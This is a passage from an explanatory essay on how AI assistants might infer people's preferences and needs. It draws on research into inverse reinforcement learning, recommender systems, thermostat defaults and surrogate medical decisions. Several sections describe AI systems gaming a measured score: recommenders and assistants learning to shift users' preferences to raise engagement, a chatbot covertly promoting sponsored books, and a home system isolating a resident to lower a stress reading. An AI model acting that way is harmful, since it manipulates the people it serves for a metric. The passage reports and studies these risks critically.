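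The researchers simulated people moving around small maps to reach squares with different rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how each one chose actions given a map and a reward function. They then searched for the reward function that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

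As the previous section explained, behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their way of choosing, so the method needs a further assumption. In one version, the researchers gave the network 7,000 examples in which they knew the reward function, and had it infer the rewards in another 1,000. In a second version, they withheld all the true rewards and first trained the network to plan perfectly, on the assumption that the simulated people were fairly good at getting what they wanted. They scored each version by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function:

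| Human model | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned, with some reward functions known | 89.5% |
| Learned, assuming fairly good choices | 85–86% |
| Assumed: random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Assumed: no mistakes | 67.0% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | −4% to 3% |

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but without some initial knowledge about the people, the inferred reward functions were useless.

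The useless versions still predicted behaviour well. For a simulated person who made no mistakes, one of them predicted 72 per cent of moves on new maps, while the more useful learned versions predicted 62 to 64 per cent. A developer who chose the human model that predicted best would have chosen one that recovered almost nothing of what the person wanted, which is a small-scale example of the problem Christiano described.

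Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural networks used for it only approximated planning. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the networks recovered about 87 per cent of the reward, while an exact planning algorithm that assumed perfect planning recovered 98.1 per cent. Shah and colleagues judged this loss to be larger than the benefit of learning the biases. But when the person made random errors, the exact algorithm recovered only 8.7 per cent.

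Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so approximation probably reduces accuracy less now, but the need for initial knowledge remains. A home system could perhaps learn what kinds of mistakes the resident makes when her aim is obvious, such as catching a train, then use this to interpret her behaviour in the kitchen. That works only if she makes the same kinds of mistakes in both situations. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

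### How accurate must the human model be?

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that some errors are harmless. If people follow the Boltzmann rule but the observer assumes the wrong β, the inferred reward function still ranks every course of action correctly. In the biscuit example, doubling the assumed β would halve the inferred difference in value but not change which food the observer infers she prefers.

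An observer that needs to know only the best course of action can be wrong about much more than β. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model still finds the best course of action as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever pattern their mistakes otherwise follow. This explains why the model works for a driver who occasionally misses a turning but fails for the resident whose habit makes biscuits her usual choice. A model that assumes people never make mistakes has no comparable tolerance.

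Other errors, such as a wrong discount factor, are much more dangerous. Estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer will rarely know a person's exact discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the resulting error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all courses of action alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. No standard method can guarantee an error below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of the person's actions.

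The kitchen example from the previous section shows how a tiny error can have such a large effect. In that example, a reward that came one step later counted for 90 per cent as much. An observer who assumes this figure could infer a reward function that adds 900 points for going down to the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. Since 90 per cent of 1,000 is 900, the two cancel out and the function fits her behaviour perfectly. But if later rewards really count for 91 per cent as much, the trip looks 10 points worse. Going down beat staying in bed by only 1.5 points, so the assistant would conclude that she should stay in bed.

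A sensible system would not infer rewards of 900 and −1,000 for walking in and out of a kitchen. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance might prevent such errors. But it is hard to do this without also ruling out the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too found a worst case, in which a person whose actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but still causes a very large error in the inferred reward. But to construct this case, they had to make the person depart from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which real people are unlikely to do.

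Hong and colleagues then proved a guarantee for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's actual ones. The number *c* is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to a change in the reward. Under this guarantee, halving the error in the human model halves the upper limit on the expected squared error in the reward. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The researchers describe a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, but the results for most of the biases they simulated matched the guarantee's prediction.

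The guarantee also covers a wrong discount factor, apparently contradicting Skalse and Abate, but it is weak for people who plan far ahead. The limit on the error in the human model includes the factor 1 / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)), where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. This is about 4 if both are near 0.5 and about 10,000 if both are near 0.99.

The researchers also tested their conclusion with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The researchers started with a model of near-perfect play and gradually blended in a model trained to imitate the real players. As the blended model came closer to the players' behaviour, the estimated position of the pad became more accurate,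 and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the estimate.

This is encouraging for tasks with a simple, known kind of goal. The landing pad's position is a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer. Nobody can similarly check how much the resident values her health compared with a biscuit.

The two groups mainly disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one reward function if the human model were right. Skalse and Abate object that this is usually false, for the reasons given in the previous section, and that Hong's condition on behaviour needs more examination. They also point out that two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank everything in opposite order. Their own results describe what a method can guarantee in the worst case, not how often large errors happen in practice. Hong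 and colleagues' more hopeful result is probably the better guide for a system that only has to decide which of two snacks someone prefers, but a system that tried to learn everything a person cares about would have far more room for error.

### When mistakes are informative

Like the random mistakes in the previous section, systematic mistakes can reveal more about someone's preferences than perfect behaviour would, if the observer understands the mistakes. A resident with complete self-control might leave the biscuits alone whether she loved them or could hardly taste them, because in both cases she cares more about her health. If she sometimes gives in, the observer can tell that biscuits tempt her.

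*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that people's mistakes can reveal their preferences. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into a lane between other cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in much the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. It is therefore easier to infer how much a driver cares about speed when the driver is short-sighted.

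The observer had to distinguish four possible sets of preferences, so without any evidence it would give each a probability of 25 per cent. After watching the most short-sighted drivers, it typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 50 per cent. After it watched those who planned furthest ahead, that probability was still about 25 per cent.

The researchers also simulated other biases in small random environments, including optimism, overestimating one's control over chance events and caring too much about the present. With enough data, all but one kind of bias could make behaviour more informative about preferences than perfect choices would be, if the bias had the right strength and the observer knew exactly how the person chose.

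When the observer wrongly treated a systematic bias as random error, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and relied on its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they never notice a larger one further away. An observer that assumes random errors will infer that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

However, the human model did not have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an observer that modeled the right kind of bias, without being given its strength, did much better than one that treated mistakes as random. Even the wrong mathematical description of short-sightedness was better than none. This suggests that a home system could benefit from accounting for the resident's struggles with temptation, even if it could not measure how strong they were.

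Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they could not check an inference against a real person's reward function. Each simulated person also had only one bias, whereas a real resident may be tired, impatient and wrong about what is in the fridge all at once. The finding that mistakes can help is a reason to study human biases, but it does not yet show that a system can use them in somebody's home.

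### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, are built to learn from behaviour on a far larger scale. They have detailed records of engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, but usually much less information about whether people are glad they clicked or watched.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that aims to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Users' preferences are inconsistent, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they actually want. In this model, users can have long sessions that do them very little good. A platform can also make changes that steadily increase engagement until users suddenly quit.

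Suppose someone gains 10 points from her first ten minutes on an app, when she catches up with friends, and loses 0.2 points for each minute after that, when she keeps scrolling because it is hard to stop. A 30-minute session is worth 6 points to her, and a 50-minute session is worth 2. Once her sessions pass 60 minutes, she is better off without the app, so she deletes it. Until then, a platform that measured only minutes would count every increase in session length as an improvement.

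More engagement can be good for users. If the platform showed her more news from close friends, she might stay longer and also be happier. Kleinberg and colleagues work out which kinds of change increase both engagement and users' welfare, and which increase one at the expense of the other. To tell these apart, a platform needs to know what kind of content it has, as well as how long people spend on it.

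In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the algorithm Twitter used to rank tweets by engagement. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They compared the tweets the algorithm selected with those users would have seen in a newest-first timeline, and examined what users said about them.

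Compared with the simple timeline, the algorithm showed more emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them, even though it used a large amount of behavioural data and the simple timeline used none.

The audit is stronger evidence than a simulation because the users and the algorithm were real, but it is a less direct test of preference inference. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by engagement, which is also commercially valuable to the company. The audit therefore shows that engagement can be a poor substitute for stated preferences, but not that a system designed to find out what people want would do equally badly.

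Stated preferences had a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection contained less angry, partisan and hostile content, but potentially more tweets that agreed with users' existing views. Some users might regret that on reflection. The researchers recommend balancing engagement and stated preferences, but the data are not enough to determine how much weight each should have.

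A proactive home assistant could easily repeat the platforms' mistake if its developers measured success by how often people accepted its offers. Offering the resident biscuits at 2 a.m. would then look like a good policy, because she would accept them on most nights, including nights when she would rather have had fruit.

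## What if preferences change, or the system changes them?

The methods described so far assume that a person's preferences stay the same while a system learns them, but Russell counted changing preferences among the main difficulties for his programme. When someone starts to behave differently, the system has to work out what changed. If it has been acting on its earlier conclusions, it may have caused the change itself.

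### Why did she turn the heating down?

Suppose the resident keeps her home at 22°C at the start of November and at 20°C by the end of the month. She may have got used to cooler rooms, so 20°C now feels right. Energy prices may have risen, in which case she likes warmth as much as before but is less willing to pay for it. She may have read that cool rooms are good for her. Or the heating system may have lowered its default setting, and she did not change it back.

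The thermostat log is the same in every case, but the explanations predict different behaviour later:

| Why the setting fell | If energy prices fall again | If the default goes back to 22°C | In a hotel where heating is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| She got used to cooler rooms | Stays at 20°C | Turns it down to 20°C | Chooses 20°C |
| Energy prices rose | Returns to 22°C | Turns it down to 20°C | Chooses 22°C |
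| She thinks cool rooms are healthy | Stays at 20°C | Turns it down to 20°C | Chooses 20°C |
| The default fell | Stays at 20°C | Leaves it at 22°C | Leaves the hotel's setting |

None of these tests can distinguish a resident who got used to cooler rooms from one who believes cooler rooms are healthy. To tell them apart, the system would have to observe what the resident does after learning that the health claim is false. The difference matters because a helpful assistant would correct a false belief but not try to change a new taste.

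Defaults affect the settings real people choose. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, changed the default on office thermostats during winter and recorded what employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. Employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less affected.

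*Nudgeable, to a degree*, an experiment in university residence halls, found that defaults persisted mainly because repeatedly changing them took effort, residents worried about other people's comfort, and some did not understand the thermostat. Some kept the default because they did not believe they could change it. A system that treated these residents' settings as preferences would wrongly infer that they liked cool rooms.

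### Learning from behaviour the system has shaped

An example using the 0.38 figure shows how a system's own actions distort what it learns. Suppose the resident always prefers 22°C, but each degree the default falls below 22°C lowers her setting by 0.38 degrees. Every week the system treats her latest setting as her preference and, to save energy, sets the new default one degree lower.

| Week | Default | Her setting, which the system takes as her preference |
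|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.00°C | 22.00°C |
| 2 | 21.00°C | 21.62°C |
| 3 | 20.62°C | 21.48°C |
| 4 | 20.48°C | 21.42°C |

Her setting levels off at about 21.4°C. The system infers that she has come to prefer a cooler home, although only its defaults have changed. If she also gradually got used to each new temperature, the setting would keep falling in this simple model, and her preference really would have changed. The constant 0.38 is a simplification, since Brown and colleagues found that cutting the default by two degrees had less effect than cutting it by one.

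This heating system gains nothing from changing what she likes, but an assistant trained to maximise its measured success might. Suppose an assistant makes ten suggestions a week for how to spend the evening, and its score is the number she accepts. She always accepts 60 per cent of suggestions to phone a friend. At first she accepts only 40 per cent of suggestions to watch a series, but each week of watching raises that rate by 15 percentage points.

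| Week | Accepted if it always suggests a friend | Total | Accepted if it always suggests a series | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 7 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 8.5 | 25 |

Suggesting friends scores higher over three weeks, but suggesting the series scores higher over four, and its lead grows every week after that. An assistant trained on long-term acceptance could therefore learn to build the habit without anyone intending it to. By the fourth week, its records would also indicate that she likes watching series best.

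*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* claims that social media algorithms already do something similar by learning to make people's clicks more predictable. The incentive is clear, but as of 2022 nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, according to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022).

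### Predicting the change in advance

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts how their preferences develop.
2. Simulate those users with the new recommender and see where their preferences end up.
3. Compare the result with changes that seem relatively safe.

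The researchers used two standards for a safe change in preferences. One was no change from the user's initial preferences. The other was the change that would happen if the user saw randomly chosen items, which approximates having no recommender. They then trained a recommender to choose items that users would value under their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random items.

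They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. The table shows how much value the chosen items had under each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with random items | Sum |
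|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by giving users things their earlier selves would not have valued. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company would certainly notice it.

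In practice, developers would not know users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained and scored recommenders using only the model learned from records. The model still scored the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

The method needs an assumed rule for how preferences produce choices, so it has the same problems as human models. It also penalizes good changes, such as when an assistant suggests swimming to someone who had never cared for it and she comes to love it. For a home assistant, developers would also need to estimate how the resident would have changed without it. Records from before it was installed, or from similar homes without one, would help.

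### Whose preferences should count?

Even if a system could perfectly predict how someone will change, it would still be unclear which of their preferences it should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

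They write the reward function as *R*_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. Over a series of situations *s* and actions *a*, the system then maximises:

*R*_θ(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *R*_θ(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*_θ(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Someone has to decide which θ to use. The researchers compared eight ways of setting the system's objective. Each either encouraged unwanted influence in some cases or made the system too cautious to be useful.

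A system that always acts on a person's initial preferences seems to have no reason to change them, but it can still serve the person badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that acted on his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was unhappy. Initial preferences may also result from earlier influence. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to win him back if he loses interest. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because he would endorse his current views each time.

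The **present self** approach scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Suppose Bob does not yet believe in conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 the first time, because he objects, and 100 each time after that, because he has become a believer. The total is positive by the third showing, so a system that plans at least three showings ahead will convert him.

A system could be judged by the preferences people end up with. People often judge their experiences more wisely in retrospect, but this standard lets the system do anything to them that they later approve of. An assistant could soothe Alice's worries about her health until she was content with fast food, and the later Alice would be satisfied. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard with the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

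Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a good immediate response but makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps showing it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. A developer could instead have the system optimize for the preferences the person would have had without it, but would give up improvements only the system could bring about. The developer could also treat one state of mind as "correct", which works if it is the right one, but someone has to choose it.

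The most cautious option allows a course of action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as doing nothing. Every version of the resident would probably want an assistant to wake her in a fire. But in Bob's case, the system may only leave him alone, and many everyday requests would raise similar disagreements between a person's earlier and later selves.

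The researchers assumed that the system already knew every version of the person's reward function and how its actions would change that function, so more sensor data would not settle whose preferences count. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory that answers this question.

### Learning which changes people accept

Russell suggested to Quanta Magazine that machines could learn people's meta-preferences, or their preferences about how their preferences change. The resident might be happy for her tastes to change because she took a cookery course, but object if they changed because an assistant had offered her biscuits every night for a month. A system that knew this could judge an influence by how it changes her tastes, without deciding whether it is better to prefer biscuits or fruit.

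Behaviour provides some evidence of meta-preferences. Someone who deletes an app or sets a time limit on it is trying to control an influence on herself. But such acts are rare, and a person can't object to an influence she hasn't noticed. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a forum post, also points out that the basic assistance game assumes people know their own reward function. It says a machine built on that game probably wouldn't correctly model how people allow their preferences to change.

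Another objection is that a system can influence meta-preferences too. Once Bob believes in conspiracies, he may think the videos showed him the truth and that watching them is an excellent way to form opinions. Asking him before he saw the videos would avoid that problem, but it would also give his earlier preferences authority over all his later ones. He might have rejected an influence he would have been right to welcome, such as a demanding teacher.

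Meta-preferences are still useful where people's judgements are stable and the influence is easy to describe. Most people could say in advance whether an assistant may flatter them or hide alternatives. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model cannot explicitly represent such judgements, a limitation they list.

### Experiments with AI assistants

Recent experiments show that conversations with AI models can change what people choose and say they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the catalogue to be "sponsored", so those books were on average no better suited to readers than the rest. Among people using a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent picked one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed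 to promote them.

Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced this share only to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 per cent still picked a sponsored book, and fewer than 15 per cent reported any bias.

An observer who saw only the choices would infer that many people liked the selected books, even though a random draw had selected them. A follow-up test might not reveal the error. Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in exchange for their book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. Most of those who kept their book still did so after learning about the sponsorship. But 61 to 70 per cent of people in each group had taken the dollar at first, so most people did not care much about their choice.

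Assistants can also change preferences without being instructed to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI model or a stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

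In a second experiment, conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Among those assigned impersonal topics, both shares barely changed.

As with the thermostat, it is unclear what changed. After the five-minute chats, people rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, so they may have wanted the same kind of support as before and learned that the AI could provide it. Shi and colleagues also relied on what people said they would choose and did not track whom those people later turned to.

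Some of the changes a system causes in people's preferences are brief. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 people advised strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The chatbot group then put slightly more weight on personal interests relative to social ones, but the difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

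People's general wishes may also be steadier than their individual choices. In 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Between those years, the share using language models daily rose from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, so the 92 per cent figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were.

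These experiments show that assistants can influence people's choices and stated preferences, an ability an assistant would need to make people easier to satisfy. But the experiments involved conversation rather than sensor data, and none tested whether an assistant would learn by itself to do this.

### The "intention economy"

Companies may want assistants that can influence what people want. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge warn of an "intention economy", in which AI assistants predict and influence what people are about to want and sell that information to businesses before people decide. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) dates their paper to 30 December 2024. In one of their examples, an assistant recalls that its user felt overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket they had discussed.

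Chaudhary and Penn describe this market as something the technology industry aspires to. Their evidence that it is coming includes OpenAI's 2023 request for data expressing human intention and Apple's tools for predicting what a user might do next. Such tools could equally serve an assistant that works only for its user, and Penn says the developments are not necessarily bad. But a company that earns a commission on cinema tickets gets paid whether its assistant detected a wish to see the film or created one, and the booking record would look the same either way.

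## Can a system judge broad human needs?

An assistant that served people's needs instead of their wishes would avoid some of these conflicts. A company can make the resident want a cinema ticket, but her life won't go badly if she stays at home. However, needs are harder to judge than wishes, and people often misjudge even much narrower questions about each other. Relatives who predict which medical treatments a patient would want are right only about two-thirds of the time. AI systems tested on real people's answers to such questions do about as well or slightly better.

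### Why needs are harder to judge

Suppose the home's records show that the resident sleeps badly, seldom has visitors and spends most evenings watching TV series. A system can use hundreds of earlier evenings to predict what she will do tonight, and it can check the prediction by bedtime. Judging whether she needs more company takes much longer. If the effect of more company takes four months to show, the system gets at most three results a year, and in the meantime she may change jobs, fall ill or get a dog.

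The system also has to weigh very different benefits against each other, because more company may leave her with less sleep, money and time alone. If she turns down a party to go to bed early, the records show what she gave up, but not whether the choice was good for her.

A person may need something she has never tried. If she has never sung in a choir, her records contain no evidence of how much she would like it. The system could look at similar people who joined one, but most of them probably joined because they expected to enjoy singing. Even if 90 per cent of them were glad they joined, that figure might not hold for everyone else. An experiment that invited people at random would give better evidence, though only about the average person.

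### Three accounts of a good life

As mentioned earlier, somebody must also decide what it means for her life to go badly. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a life go well, and each would have a system look for something different:

| Account | Her life goes well if | What a system would try to measure | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences | She gets what she wants, or what she would want after informed thought | Choices, answers and considered judgements | She has stopped wanting friends because she expects to have none |
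| Experienced wellbeing | It feels good to live it | Her mood from moment to moment | She spends a miserable year training for a job she loves |
| Basic needs | She has certain things that everyone needs | Sleep, illness, warmth, money and contact with others | She lives alone, sees nobody and is content |

Sensors are poor at measuring feelings such as stress, as described earlier, which makes experienced wellbeing a difficult target for them. It also matters when a system measures wellbeing. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argues that a person's "experiencing self" and "remembering self" disagree about how good an experience was. On a long hike, the resident might report every hour that she is cold and tired, then remember it as the best day of her month. A system that added up the hourly reports would steer her away from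 hiking, while one that relied on her memories would encourage it.

A system can check some items on a list of basic needs without knowing what a person is thinking. Home sensors can record that the bedroom is 12°C or that nobody has cooked for three days. But somebody has to write the list and decide how much of each item is enough. The social scientists Len Doyal and Ian Gough base their list on physical health and autonomy, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's has ten entries, including play. Sensors also measure some items much better than others, since they can count phone calls but can't tell how many friends someone has.

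All three accounts lead to the same judgement in many extreme cases. Someone with untreated pneumonia in a freezing flat is doing badly on any of them, so a system could recognise some serious needs even if we don't know which account is correct. The choice of account matters more for the resident, who is warm, fed and possibly lonely.

### The case against preferences

AI researchers mostly try to align AI systems with human preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach is mistaken even when a system serves only one person.

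Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, in part, that people cannot always rank their options. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in one country would make it the better choice, but most people would still be torn. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The paper cites experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences.

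Standard reward functions also score one moment at a time. They cannot represent the wish to keep a promise or to have a life that makes sense as a whole unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. Many broad needs are similarly long-term.

A ranking also leaves out a person's reasons. As with the resident's heating, someone could make the same choice for different reasons, which would lead to different behaviour later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and friendship, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. They think language models could supply approximate meanings for concepts such as health, but would by themselves be poor models of people.

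They conclude that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good human assistant would not keep bringing biscuits to someone trying to stop eating them, even if that person accepted them every time.

A defender of preferences could reply that this argument applies only to revealed preferences. Reflective preferences already take account of a person's reasons, so a system that served them would also stop bringing the biscuits. This answers the example well, but people's rankings can still have gaps, since someone may be torn even after years of thought.

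Preferences can also be a useful approximation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions are practical because they are compact. They accept learning them for narrow tasks where people will trade one value against another. Heating is probably such a task, but caring for someone's whole life isn't.

A third reply is that a good assistant still has to know what its user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful starts with estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. Their proposal therefore does not remove the difficulties described in earlier sections. It also adds a risk of paternalism, because a company could define a "good assistant" as one that overrules its users. Requiring agreement from everyone affected would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to organise it. Their criticism of preferences is more convincing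 than their proposed replacement, which is still a research agenda.

### When a home minimises stress

Since nobody can measure needs directly, developers would probably choose something that they can measure. Suppose a home system tries to minimise the average stress score on the resident's wristband during her 112 waking hours a week. In this invented week, the last column shows how far the average would fall if she rested instead:

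| Activity | Hours | Stress score | Fall in weekly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest and quiet activities | 101 | 20 | – |
| Exercise | 3 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Seeing friends at home | 6 | 45 | 1.3 |
| Arguing with her landlord | 2 | 70 | 0.9 |

The average score is 23.8, and the lowest the system can achieve is 20. More than three-quarters of the possible reduction comes from ending exercise and visits. The system could learn to isolate her without being programmed to, by learning that suggesting a rest day lowers the score and that guests leave earlier when the living room is cold.

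The stress score might still be informative before anyone tries to minimise it. Someone who argues with her landlord every week probably has a higher score and a worse life. But a system that selects actions by their effect on the score will favour any action that lowers it, including those that make her life worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

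The developers could exclude readings taken during exercise, but then visits would become the best thing to cut. They could add points for visits, but then they would have to decide how many points of stress a visit is worth, and the single score had seemed to avoid weighing such different goods against each other. A longer horizon would help with exercise, since regular training tends to lower a person's resting heart rate over several months, but it would not necessarily help with visits with friends.

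Another option is to set minimum levels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention methods that keep some values within limits while maximising others. Developers could require the home to allow at least two exercise sessions and one visit a week before it reduced stress. This would prevent the worst outcome, but the system would still have an incentive to hold visits at exactly one and to discourage anything exciting the developers left off the list, such as rehearsing for a concert.

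### How well do relatives know what someone would want?

People face a related problem in medicine. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask a relative to decide on the patient's behalf. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for such decisions. Under "substituted judgment", the relative chooses what the patient would have chosen, which is a judgment about preference. Under "best interests", the relative chooses what is best for the patient's overall wellbeing, which is closer to a judgment about need.

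Researchers have mostly tested the first. They describe a medical situation to a patient who is well enough to answer, ask which treatments the patient would want, and separately ask a relative to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, combined 16 such studies. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same researchers report that the studies covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, and that relatives and other chosen representatives predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

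Representatives whom the patients had chosen themselves were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by default, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a newer review, includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion to markedly better predictions. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such talks usually seem to make relatives less likely to answer "I don't know" but no more accurate.

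A figure such as 68 per cent also needs a baseline. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered four decisions about stroke treatment. Relatives predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug with 96 per cent accuracy. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted it, so guessing "yes" every time would have been slightly more accurate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18 for that decision. For a decision about joining a medical trial, it was −0.02.

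Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule that used no information about the individual. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise do not. On the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with the relatives' predictions, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the relatives 78.4 per cent. Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

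The relatives had often known the patient for decades, yet they predicted these choices no better than a rule about people in general. Ordinary life may contain little evidence about decisions a person has never faced, so even years of home recordings may not reveal what that person needs.

The studies have a weakness as a baseline for needs, however, because relatives may care more about the patient's welfare than about predicting their answer. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of the 26 experienced decision-makers interviewed said they would not use software that predicted the patient's preferences, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites another study in which 78 per cent focused more on wellbeing than on preferences. These studies can't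 show how accurately relatives judge wellbeing, because they have no correct answer to compare those judgments with.

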